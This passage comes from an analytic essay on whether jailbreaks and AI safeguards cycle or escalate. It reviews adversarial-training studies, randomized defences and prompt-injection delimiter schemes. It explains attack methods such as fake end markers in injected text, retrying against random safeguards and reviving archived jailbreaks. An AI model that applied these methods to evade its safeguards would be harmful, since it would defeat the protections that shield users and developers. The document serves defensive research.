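Both papers could be partly right. Strong all-round players may form a ranking among themselves, while a poor player with one special trick can still beat the best of them. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that training a program to beat particular opponents could produce a weak strategy of this kind. A jailbreak is more like the player with one trick than the strong all-round player, because it only has to defeat the safeguard it targets.

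### Splitting a table into a ranking and a loop

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for dividing a table of results into a part that ratings explain and a part that they don't. Each competitor's rating is its average margin against everyone, counting a margin of zero against itself. For any two competitors, the difference between their ratings is the ranking part of their result, and the rest is the cyclic part.

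Suppose that each pair plays 20 games. A beats B 15–5, B beats C 15–5, and C beats A 12–8. The ratings are

- A: (10 − 4)/3 = 2
- B: (10 − 10)/3 = 0
- C: (4 − 10)/3 = −2

| Pairing | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| B against C | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| C against A | +4 | −4 | +8 |

The ratings favour A over C by 4, but the cyclic part favours C by 8, so C wins.

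If A beat B 14–6, B beat C 14–6 and A beat C 15–5, the ratings would be 6, 0 and −6, and the cyclic part would be only 2. That is too small to overcome the gap of 12 between A and C, so the three competitors form a perfect ranking even though the cyclic part isn't zero.

Ratings can fail badly when the cyclic part is large. Balduzzi and colleagues describe results among two versions of AlphaGo, A and B, and another Go program, Zen. A beat B 70% of the time, B always beat Zen, and Zen beat A 60% of the time. Elo ratings, which chess players use, predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

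The same idea works for attacks and safeguards. We can rate each attack by its average success and each safeguard by its average resistance, then measure how much of the variation in the table these ratings explain. In the earlier cyclic table, where each attack defeated exactly one safeguard, the ratings explain none of it because all the attacks have the same average and so do all the safeguards.

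In the escalation table, each new safeguard blocked everything its predecessors had blocked, and the table contains no cycle. The ratings still explain only two-thirds of the variation, so a developer who treated the unexplained third as a measure of cycling would be misled.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes a similar point about games between players, which can have a complete ranking even when the results don't fit a single rating for each player. It proposes splitting a table of results into simpler games that are generally either wholly ranked or wholly cyclic. But *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives rare examples of fully ranked games that a closely related method splits into only cyclic parts. Finding an actual loop of best responses is therefore a safer way to show that attacks and safeguards form a cycle.

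### Attackers and developers design their moves

A mutation is a random change to a parent, but an attacker can start from scratch, combine two old ideas or borrow one from another field. If a new attack is unrelated to existing ones, inheritance no longer suppresses loops. In the model of Park and colleagues, that would raise the share of loops from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 13.

An attacker may need to change an old attack only slightly to beat a new defence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied a version of KataGo whose training had included examples of an adversary's winning trick. The original adversary never beat this version. After further training, which took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, it won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Another adversary, trained from an earlier starting point,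 learned a quite different trick.

The effect of designing new moves also depends on which opponents they are designed to beat. In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model wrote programs to defeat particular opponents written by humans. Together, the new programs beat or tied 96% of the 294 human programs, but a single one beat or tied only about 28% on average. Specialists like these can easily form loops. The programs became better against opponents they had never faced when the model wrote them over many rounds, each against earlier winners. They improved even when each new program faced only the latest winner, though that contest still produced loops.

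Designing new moves can therefore strengthen or weaken a cycle. Attackers who target one safeguard tend to produce jailbreaks that work mainly against that safeguard, while developers usually want a safeguard that works against all jailbreaks.

### They can foresee replies

Bacteria respond only to the competitors they meet, but the adversary that beat KataGo used KataGo's own network to predict its replies and chose its moves accordingly. Predicting an opponent's replies makes it easier to exploit one that doesn't change.

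The chase can stop when both sides look ahead. A developer who sees where the cycle in the earlier table leads has little reason to start following it, and could instead look for a way to combine the safeguards or choose among them unpredictably.

The results in the table would not change, so the loop would still exist even though nobody was moving through it. This weakens the cycle and also changes what a cycle means. A contest between people with foresight might look steady even though the table contains a loop.

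A developer can't easily predict a jailbreak that nobody has invented, so foresight helps most when competitors rotate among known moves.

### They copy one another

People are most like the populations in the classic models when they copy each other. Cebra and Strang note that imitation can approximate the replicator equation, so if jailbreaks already formed a loop, copying would help drive it.

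Copying also makes new loops less likely when it leads everyone to use variations on the same idea. A hundred slight variants of a popular jailbreak will probably succeed and fail against the same safeguards.

But people can copy from anywhere, unlike bacteria that mostly inherit from a single parent. An attacker can try a method developed for one model on an unrelated one. Wang and colleagues found that their Go adversary could beat other strong programs without further training, and that human experts could learn its strategy and win with it. An imported move resembles a migrant more than a mutant, and Park and colleagues expect migrants to form more loops.

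### They keep archives

Extinction ends a cycle in the classic models unless individuals can switch back to the lost type. An abandoned jailbreak can return without effort because someone has saved the text. Archives therefore make an existing cycle much harder to end. They also make survival a weaker sign of success, because a saved jailbreak might have stopped working long ago.

Developers also keep archives, and testing patches against old attacks has the opposite effect. Attackers have the easier job because storing a jailbreak takes no effort, while retesting it does.

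The question of how large the developer's archive must be resembles one that Czarnecki and colleagues studied in games where both players choose from the same strategies. In their simulations, a learner kept a limited collection of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a new one that beat the collection on average. In the real games, the learner cycled through strategies when the collection was small, but almost always reached the best ones once it was large enough. In a purely cyclic game, no size was enough.

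They also proved that if a collection contains every strategy in one of the groups described earlier, anything that beats the whole collection must come from a higher group. By analogy, collecting a few examples of every kind of jailbreak in use would protect a developer more than collecting a thousand variants of one.

In *Digital Red Queen*, cycling decreased but did not end when each new program had to face the winners of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the latest one. The number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77%.

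## Do records of attack and defence show cycles or escalation?

The records published so far look more like escalation than cycles. In several AI training runs, later attackers did better against all the saved versions of the defender, and later defenders held up better against old attacks. But most of the teams designed their training to prevent cycling, so the absence of cycles is weaker evidence against cycling than it seems. The evidence from AI systems in public use is limited.

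### Testing opponents from the past and the future

Biologists who study parasites and their hosts also need to tell escalation from cycling, and they use time-shift experiments to do it. They freeze samples of both as they evolve, then thaw them and test hosts against parasites from the hosts' past, present and future.

Suppose a developer introduces a safeguard in each round, and attackers answer with an attack that beats it. The table shows how the safeguard from round 4 would do against attacks from rounds 1 to 7. In the escalating contest, each new safeguard blocks all earlier attacks, and each new attack works on all earlier safeguards. In the cycling contest, the same three safeguards and three attacks keep repeating.

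| Attack from round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Cycling | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Works |

The two contests look identical from round 2 to round 4, so a developer who checks only that a patch stops the latest attack can't tell them apart. Testing against later attacks (rounds 5 and 6) or older ones (round 1) shows the difference.

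In a founding experiment of this kind, published in 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey grew a bacterium together with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, for hundreds of bacterial generations. Bacteria from a given point in the experiment resisted earlier phages better than later ones. Over time, the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria. This is escalation. In the experiment that Buckingham and Ashby describe, escalation later gave way to fluctuations.

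Time-shift experiments are easier with AI models than with bacteria. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training, so they can run an old attacker against a new defender.

### Dips that were not cycles

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when its attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task. OpenAI studied how such a contest develops in controlled experiments with a different attacker and a smaller defender from the GPT-5 series. The attacks were direct prompt injections, OpenAI's term for chat messages that try to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's.

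The attack success rate rose and fell repeatedly during training, as the attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Anyone who saw only this curve might suspect a cycle.

OpenAI then matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost uniformly better at breaking all the defender checkpoints. If the attacker had been cycling, it would have lost its ability to beat some defenders and regained it later. Its strategies also became more elaborate. Simple attempts to override instructions came early in training, and attacks such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning emerged only later.

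This result may depend on both sides learning. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker improved mainly against the defender it practised against and did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on one kind of attack. Attackers that specialise like this could form cycles more easily.

### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then ran a red-teaming exercise in which GPT-Red tried to break each model since GPT-5.3. The success rate fell with each generation and was below 4% of attempts for GPT-5.6. The conditions of the exercise matter:

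- The scenarios came from a 2025 competition on prompt injection and were not part of the training.
- GPT-Red could try out drafts on the target model before submitting an attack.
- The models had none of the extra protections that surround them in OpenAI's products, so OpenAI thinks the test overstates the risk from real attackers.
- GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

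Because of the last condition, this tested an attacker from the defender's past. Such an attacker should do badly whether the contest is escalating or cycling. A successor to GPT-Red that had trained against GPT-5.6 would be a more informative opponent.

GPT-5.6 did less well against some other attacks. OpenAI had sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Across this and other tests that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors account for some of the failures.

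Two further results fit escalation. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on a range of GPT models, they worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. The attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition all failed against the newer GPT-5.6, apart from one apparent success that turned out to be a grading error.

### An attacker that got worse

A low attack success rate can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker is weak. Researchers who look only at the two models they are training together may not know which.

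*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, switching every 15 steps. The attacker rewrites requests to disguise them, and the defender has to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles, which Wen and colleagues argue pulls the same parameters in opposite directions. On one set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time against the original model, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC.

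Wen and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved at first, but the defender adapted quickly and the results stabilised. They concluded that the game was approaching an equilibrium.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, suggests that MAGIC's attacker was also getting worse. It tested that attacker on four models not used in its training and compared it with the attacker from DACE's own system. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests once, and the table gives the share that worked.

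| Attacker | Average on four outside models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.46% | 10.50% | 10.33% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88% | 7.67% | 4.00% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33% | 3.83% | 3.67% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.46% | 15.00% | 4.50% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71% | 16.33% | 5.33% |

Between steps 150 and 300, the MAGIC attacker's average success rate on the outside models fell from 43.88% to 14.33%, below that of a model with no attack training. The outside models had not changed, so the attacker must have become worse at attacking them.

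The MAGIC attacker did worse against all four outside models and against its own training partner, which is evidence of collapse rather than a cycle. In a cycle, an attacker that had moved on to another strategy would probably do worse against some models and better against others, and it would recover at some point. The data cover only two points in time, so they couldn't show a recovery even if there was one.

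### What collapsed?

Yu and colleagues blame a loss of variety. They sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of disguise. They use entropy to measure how evenly an attacker spreads its attacks over the cells. Entropy is highest when every cell is equally common and zero when all the attacks fall into one cell. They count an attacker's strategy as collapsed if its entropy falls below a chosen fraction of the maximum.

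In the last 15 steps of training, the MAGIC attacker used 46% of the cells and the DACE attacker used 88%. But their entropy, the measure used in the definition, was almost the same, at 71% of the maximum for MAGIC and 72% for DACE, so many of the extra cells must have held very few attacks. Such a small difference in entropy seems unlikely to explain why one attacker became nearly five times as successful as the other.

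Another possible explanation is that the attacker ran out of useful feedback. It learns by comparing four attacks on the same request, and if all four fail in the same way, it has no basis for ranking them. When each attack has a 4% chance of working, about 85% of such groups contain no success. MAGIC's settings also put no penalty on drifting from the starting model, while DACE's included a small one. Wen and colleagues stopped their own training at step 200, so the weak attacker at step 300 was trained for longer than they recommended.

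### Replaying old attacks

A defender can also get worse, which Yu and colleagues call adversarial forgetting. They designed DACE to prevent this by training the defender against old attacks as well as new ones.

Every attack that works goes into an archive. In each training step, the defender faces 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive. To choose the old ones, DACE estimates how dangerous each attack still is from its record of s successes and f failures:

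estimated danger = (1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

An attack enters with one success, so its estimated success rate starts at 2/3. One block by the defender lowers the estimate to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5. DACE deletes attacks with estimates below 0.45, so two blocks are enough to remove this one if we ignore the effect of age. Older results gradually lose weight, which makes the estimates less certain. DACE chooses attacks partly at random so that uncertain ones are occasionally tested again.

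This should interrupt a cycle, because an old attack can't become effective again unnoticed while the defender keeps practising against it. But once DACE deletes an attack from the archive, the defender stops practising against it. If the defender later became vulnerable to that attack again, the archive would not reveal this unless the attacker rediscovered something similar. Yu and colleagues reward the attacker for using neglected cells of the grid, which makes rediscovery more likely.

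To see how much the archive helps, they trained one defender with it and one without. They then tested each final defender against 4,000 attacks from each of three stages of its own run.

| Attacks from around | Success with the archive | Success without the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 7.29% | 24.48% |
| Step 200 | 7.75% | 20.09% |
| Step 300 | 8.13% | 12.76% |

In the version trained without the archive, the oldest attacks worked almost twice as often as the newest. In a purely escalating contest, the oldest attacks should be the least successful. This result is the closest any of these training runs comes to evidence of cycling, but Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, and the early attacks may have been harder to block.

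It still doesn't show that an attack started working again after being blocked, because the defender might never have learned to block it. Showing a return takes at least three measurements, in which the attack works, then fails, then works again.

The paper's definition of forgetting has the same weakness. It takes the attacks that worked at an earlier time and measures how much their average success rate has risen since. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 80% at step 300. The defender has learned to block it and then forgotten how, but the rise from step 100 to step 300 is zero. Measuring from step 200 would also miss the forgetting, because the definition counts only attacks that were working at the starting point.

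### What DACE's own grid shows

Yu and colleagues also matched DACE's attackers and defenders from different rounds. Later attackers succeeded more often against any given defender, and later defenders blocked more attacks from any given attacker. Between 1.56% and 3.44% of attacks worked when both sides came from the same round, and at most 1.88% worked when the attacker came from an earlier round than the defender.

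This is escalation, and Yu and colleagues note that there was no oscillation. The numbers are small, though. The percentages are consistent with a test of 320 requests, in which 1.56% would be 5 successes and 3.44% would be 11. The system also included an archive meant to stop the defender from forgetting, so the lack of cycles in the grid may mean that the archive worked, but we can't tell what would have happened without it.

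Simple escalation can't explain one result from the comparison with outside models. At step 300, DACE's attacker was about twice as successful as the untrained model against the four outside models overall, and it did better against each one. But against DACE's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded on only 32 of the 600 requests, while the untrained model succeeded on 62. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of requests. MAGIC's attacker was also less successful than the untrained model against MAGIC's defender.

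Yu and colleagues take the trained attacker's low success rate as a sign of a strong defence, which is reasonable, since the untrained model didn't do well either. But the reversal means that the defender had learned to resist its training partner in particular. No single ranking of attackers from weak to strong fits every defender here. A cycle requires reversals like this, but they can also occur without one.

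### Why winning in training doesn't last

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a system in which an attacker and a defender improve in turns. The team gave the attacker a head start by having GPT-4o extract strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. After the first round of training, the attacker had a 73% success rate against the original defender, which was already one of the most robust models available. By the end, the defender had reduced that rate to 7%. In the team's tests on new attacks, the attacker got eight tries at each harmful goal and needed only one to succeed.

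The attacker's strategies changed between the two rounds. Role-playing and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of successful attacks in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions largely replaced them. This change could be the start of a cycle or one step in an escalation. Two rounds are too few to tell, because it takes at least three for a strategy to fall out of use and return.

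Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by training the original defender in each round on the successful attacks they had collected, instead of continuing from the latest version.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released versions of this defender and MAGIC's against an outside attacker, which succeeded more than 92% of the time against every version.

The rates of 7% and 92% are not directly comparable, because the attackers differ and may have had different numbers of tries. In DARWIN's main tests, an attacker could query its target up to 60 times per request. If the same limit applied here and tries were independent, an attack that worked on about 4% of tries would succeed at least once for 92% of requests.

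Still, the result shows that a win in training can be weak evidence that a defender will withstand real attackers. The defender learns to resist the attacks that its training partner happens to produce. Once it succeeds, the partner may stop improving, as MAGIC's attacker did, leaving the defender with nothing harder to practise on. Real attackers can use methods that neither model has encountered.

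DACE and MAGIC both use the model Qwen3Guard during training to judge whether answers are harmful, then use it again to score the finished defender. When Yu and colleagues switched to two judges not used in training, the success rate of one set of disguised requests against DACE's defender rose from 6.8% to 25.7% with each judge. They accept that the near-zero rates in their main results came from scoring the defender with the judge it had trained on. The comparison with MAGIC held up better, with DACE ahead on 22 of 24 measures of attack success.

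Changing the form of the attack can also undo much of the gain from training. DACE trained on single messages, and Yu and colleagues tested it with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. At least one of ten attack strategies worked for 79.1% of the harmful goals, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC, 89.9% for Self-RedTeam and 94.9% for the original model. DACE's training still helped against a kind of attack it had not included.

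### When escalation is built in

DARWIN also trains a defender, a classifier that screens requests before they reach a language model. Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the classifier at several stages and tested them against one another. Later attackers did better against earlier classifiers, and one late attacker succeeded against the first classifier 84% of the time. Later classifiers were better at stopping earlier attackers.

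DARWIN's design almost guarantees the attacker's half of this pattern. Its attacker keeps a collection of strategies that grows from 50 to 200 and removes only duplicates, so a later attacker can do nearly everything an earlier one could. Human attackers also keep archives, so the design is realistic, but it can't show whether attackers who replaced their old strategies would have cycled.

The classifier's results on families of attack left out of its training are a better sign of lasting progress. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the first classifier and 26% against the last. When the classifier trained against an attacker whose collection stayed at 50 strategies, the rate fell only to 49%. Training against a changing opponent seems to teach a defender something that carries over to unfamiliar attacks, though about a quarter of them still succeeded.

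### What do released models show?

Nobody has published tests of every combination of old and new attacks against old and new versions of AI systems in public use. The available results cover a few of these combinations.

Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute took minutes to break the older of the two models he compared and hours to break the newer one. This fits escalation and counts slightly against cycling. If old jailbreaks regularly started working again, experts who had kept them should be able to break new models quickly. The result is evidence against cycling only if the team tried its old attacks first. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, especially if they had different kinds of safeguard.

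Anthropic tested its patch for Claude Fable 5 against a recent attack. A new safeguard should do well in such a test whether attack and defence are cycling or escalating. The result doesn't show whether the patch made any older attacks work again.

Published success rates vary too much with the method to fill in the rest of the grid. Qi and colleagues reached 93.7% against GPT-5.5 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The best attack Yu and colleagues tried on the same model, also with HarmBench requests, reached 20.94%. The attackers were different, and the second team used GPT-5.5 through a service that filtered out blatantly harmful prompts before they reached the model. If the two results had come from successive versions of a model, readers could easily have mistaken the lower one for a large improvement in safety.

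None of these studies reports a jailbreak that worked on one released model, failed on the next and worked again on a third, but none systematically tested for this pattern.

### What would settle the question

A decisive dataset would record the results of testing every known attack on every version of a system over several years, with dates for both the attacks and the versions. The table that Raj and Deb propose, with every jailbreak tested against every safeguard, would serve if its rows and columns were ordered by date. Each version should include the classifiers and standing instructions as well as the model, because a patch to any of them could block an old attack or allow it to work again.

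The dataset would have to keep attacks that have stopped working, since only those can return. It should record families of attack as well as exact wordings, because an old idea might come back in a slightly different form, as when an adversary adapted its trick to beat the retrained version of KataGo.

Each test needs enough tries to distinguish an attack's real return from luck. If an attack works 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that 20 tries will all fail, and the attack will look blocked when it isn't. With 100 tries, the chance is about 0.003%. Testing 500 attacks on 10 versions would then take 500,000 tries. Some attacks would still seem to return by chance, so researchers would need to retest those. A single judge that no developer had used in training should score everything.

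To detect a strict-lax cycle, the dataset would also need to include each version's false refusal rate and the number of attacks people attempted while that version was in use. The cycle would show up in these figures even if no individual jailbreak ever came back.

Developers could build most of this from their own records. Outsiders could do the same for models whose weights are public, because old versions remain available after new ones come out. For other systems, outsiders would have to start saving results now, before companies withdraw the current versions.

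## Does choosing safeguards at random hold attackers back?

Choosing safeguards at random makes any single attempt less likely to work, but an attacker who can keep trying will usually get through. Running several safeguards together generally works better than choosing among them at random, if the developer has the resources to do it.

### Chance and deliberate randomness

In the ecological models, randomness means chance events, such as which individuals meet and which die. In a well-mixed population, these events tend to drive types extinct. A developer who picks safeguards at random does so deliberately, to hide which safeguard an attacker will face.

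We shouldn't expect the lottery to wipe out jailbreaks the way chance can wipe out bacteria. In the earlier cyclic table, where each safeguard fails against one attack, the best lottery makes all the attacks equally effective, so attackers have no reason to give any of them up. No safeguard disappears either, because the developer can always draw it again.

### What a lottery guarantees

In that table, each attack beats only the safeguard with the same number. If one of the three safeguards is drawn at random for each request, with equal odds, every attack has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Knowing the odds doesn't help attackers, because they would need to know which safeguard was drawn.

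Equal odds are best here only because the table is symmetrical. Suppose that Attack 1 always beats Safeguard 1, Attack 2 beats Safeguard 2 half the time, and Attack 3 beats Safeguard 3 a quarter of the time. A developer who had to pick one safeguard would pick Safeguard 3 and let 25% of attacks through. Drawing the three with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 lowers this to 1/7, or about 14%, whichever attack comes:

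1/7 × 1 = 2/7 × 1/2 = 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7.

Safeguard 1 is the weakest, but it is still worth using occasionally because it stops Attacks 2 and 3.

The same calculation works for bigger tables. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) turns a set of known attacks and defences into a finite zero-sum game, which can be solved quickly by linear programming. The solution covers only the attacks in the table, so a new attack that beats every safeguard will work every time, whatever the odds of choosing each safeguard.

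### What theorists have proved about random classifiers

Most of the theory concerns classifiers, often of images, and attackers who change an input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Jailbreaks can change a request beyond recognition, so the results don't directly apply to them. But the results still show what choosing at random can and can't achieve.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game between an attacker and a defender who chooses a classifier with two labels. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input it changes or for how far it moves them. They proved that no pair of a fixed classifier and a fixed attack is stable. The best attack changes only inputs near the classifier's boundary, and the defender's best reply is to relabel the area where those inputs end up,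 after which the old attack is no longer the best one.

They also proved that a developer can improve on any fixed classifier by choosing at random between it and a second one, using the original most of the time. The second is the classifier that does best against the best attack on the original. These results depend on the attacker facing a penalty for changing inputs. Without this penalty, an attacker may change inputs even when doing so gains nothing, and a fixed classifier can then be part of a stable outcome.

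Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let both sides randomise. They proved that, under mild conditions on how errors are scored, at least an approximate equilibrium exists for any number of labels. The developer can therefore announce the odds of each choice in advance without losing anything.

The experiments are less convincing than the proofs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Pinot and colleagues' mixture of two classifiers labelled 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier with standard adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues gained just over one percentage point, and training two to four classifiers took about four to twelve times as long as training one. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag,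 2023) reports that later work found such mixtures more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

### When a mixture beats its best member

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a lottery helps. For each input, they compare two quantities. One is the share of the mixture that an attacker could fool by attacking each classifier separately. The other is the largest share that a single attack can fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a simple guessing game, and they proved that

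error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap.

In the three-safeguard example, attackers can beat each safeguard separately, so the average error is 1. Any single attack beats only one of the three, so the mixture's error is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3. If one attack beat all three safeguards, the gap would be zero and choosing at random would not help.

A lottery beats the best single safeguard only if the gap is larger than the difference between the average safeguard's error and the best one's. Adding a poor safeguard can therefore make the lottery worse, even if that safeguard has unusual weaknesses.

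Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe a family of classifiers with no gap at all, whose boundaries run parallel to one another. A single classifier set to different levels of strictness is similar, because a prompt that gets past the strictest setting gets past the others too. Drawing the setting at random won't confuse an attacker who has such a prompt. (In the strict-lax game, a random schedule works differently, by making attempts unprofitable.)

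### Why a vote can beat a lottery

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, when there are only two labels, some fixed rule is always at least as robust as choosing among rules at random. For safeguards, that fixed rule is a vote, in which the developer runs all of them and blocks the request if enough of them flag it.

The proof is that a lottery with equal odds has an error equal to the average error of all the possible voting rules, so some voting rule must do at least as well as the lottery.

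The table applies this to the three safeguards. It assumes that each one wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, independently of the others.

| Rule | Attacks that work | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one safeguard at random | 33.3% | 1% |
| Block if any safeguard flags the request | 0% | 2.97% |
| Block if at least two flag it | 0% | 0.03% |
| Block only if all three flag it | 100% | 0.0001% |

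Blocking a request on any single flag stops every attack but also about 3% of legitimate requests (1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%). In both columns, the lottery's figure is the average of the figures for the three voting rules below it.

In this example, a majority vote hardly ever refuses a legitimate request, and it stops every attack because each one beats only one safeguard. If someone managed to combine Attacks 1 and 2 in one prompt, that prompt would get past a majority vote and would beat the lottery two times out of three. Blocking on any flag would still stop it.

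The three safeguards' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. For example, all three might flag a biologist's legitimate question about a dangerous virus. If they always made the same mistakes, every rule in the table, including blocking on any flag, would refuse 1% of legitimate requests.

The theorem covers only two labels, such as "block" and "allow". Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention an example with more than two labels where the best classifier has to be random, and *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases. A model that can answer a request, refuse it or offer a safer alternative has three options, so a fixed rule may not always be best for it.

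### What happens when attackers try again

All these theorems are about the average error on a single try. If the safeguard is drawn at random again for each request, Attack 1 fails ten times in a row with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so an attacker who sends it ten times has about a 98.3% chance of getting through at least once.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe how attackers can get past a random defense by repeating the same input. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They studied an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. When they made the classifier use the same noise every time, attackers gained nothing by sending the same image again. The random version was less robust against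 repeated tries, even with 100 copies per vote.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helped against attackers who don't rely on repetition. They made fixed versions of three published defences, and two of these did about as well as the originals. The third labelled only 67% of images correctly under attack, against 88% for the random original, but switching among just three fixed noise patterns matched the original. Most of the protection evidently came from parts of these defences other than the randomness.

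A developer could keep attackers from gaining anything by retrying if it drew a safeguard at random once for each account and kept it. Attack 1 would then work every time on a third of accounts and never on the rest.

The table gives the chance of at least one success in the three-safeguard example.

| What the attacker does | Fresh draw per request | One draw per account |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one attack once | 33.3% | 33.3% |
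| Tries one attack ten times on one account | 98.3% | 33.3% |
| Tries all three attacks once each on one account | 70.4% | 100% |
| Tries one attack once on each of ten accounts | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Choosing a safeguard at random once per account works better than choosing a new one for each attempt if the attacker has only one attack and one account, but worse if the attacker knows all three attacks, because one of them is certain to work. When the safeguard is chosen again for each attempt, switching attacks is no better than repeating the same one.

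The developer could also limit the number of tries. If every blocked request led to a suspension, an attacker would have only a one-in-three chance of success per account. But with a false refusal rate of 1%, a legitimate user who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The developer would therefore have to tolerate several blocked requests per account, and each would give attackers another try.

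### SmoothLLM's mixed results

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority of the responses. The idea is that a jailbreak may depend on exact wording, while an ordinary request still makes sense with a few typos.

Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes results from the earlier MAGIC paper for SmoothLLM on three models. The table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests for which an attack worked, without SmoothLLM and then with it.

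| Type of attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.62% → 19.38% | 17.81% → 9.06% | 26.67% → 20.31% |
| Search guided by the model's gradients | 43.90% → 20.00% | 44.69% → 17.19% | 20.63% → 11.88% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 47.81% → 62.19% | 42.19% → 48.88% | 34.69% → 41.88% |
| Rewriting by a language model, method A | 44.38% → 30.63% | 31.88% → 20.94% | 37.19% → 32.18% |
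| Rewriting by a language model, method B | 63.75% → 61.25% | 49.69% → 40.63% | 45.93% → 50.63% |
| Rewriting by a language model, method C | 75.00% → 70.31% | 79.06% → 45.31% | 59.69% → 66.25% |

SmoothLLM lowered the attack success rate in 13 of the 18 comparisons and raised it in five. It worked best against gradient-guided search, whose success rate fell by more than half on both Qwen models. These attacks tend to produce strings that look like gibberish and stop working when a few characters change.

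Evolutionary search became more successful on all three models under SmoothLLM, the only defence in the comparison that had this effect. If each figure comes from about 320 requests, as most of the percentages suggest, the 14-point rise on the smaller Qwen model is too large to be luck. The rises of about seven points on the other two models could be luck, although it would be a coincidence for all three to go the same way. This may be because the attack produces readable prompts that still work with a few typos, while the typos make it harder for the model to recognise a harmful request.

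The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the random changes from that of the vote. Testing a version of SmoothLLM that always made the same changes to a given prompt would help separate the two, and attackers would have no reason to send that version the same prompt twice.

### Safeguards that keep moving

A moving-target safeguard changes some detail of a system so often that what attackers learn about it soon becomes useless. Recent tests have applied this idea to prompt injection. Many applications put markers before and after outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between the markers. An attacker who knows the markers can include a fake end marker, so the text after it seems to come from the developer.

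Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed choosing the markers at random from a list for each request. If the list contains n pairs of markers and the attacker knows all of them, the chance that an attack succeeds is

1/n + (n − 1)/n × p,

where p is the chance that it works despite a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and a p of 5%, this is 5.95%. A longer list can never bring it below 5%, so beyond a certain point the developer has to find markers that the model respects more reliably. Repetition matters here too. Ten independent tries at 5.95% each would give the attacker about a 46% chance of success.

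Wang and colleagues used a language model to vary their best markers over several rounds, ending with 84 pairs. They then tested 1,200 attacks of 12 known kinds. The share that succeeded ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on a Llama 3 model.

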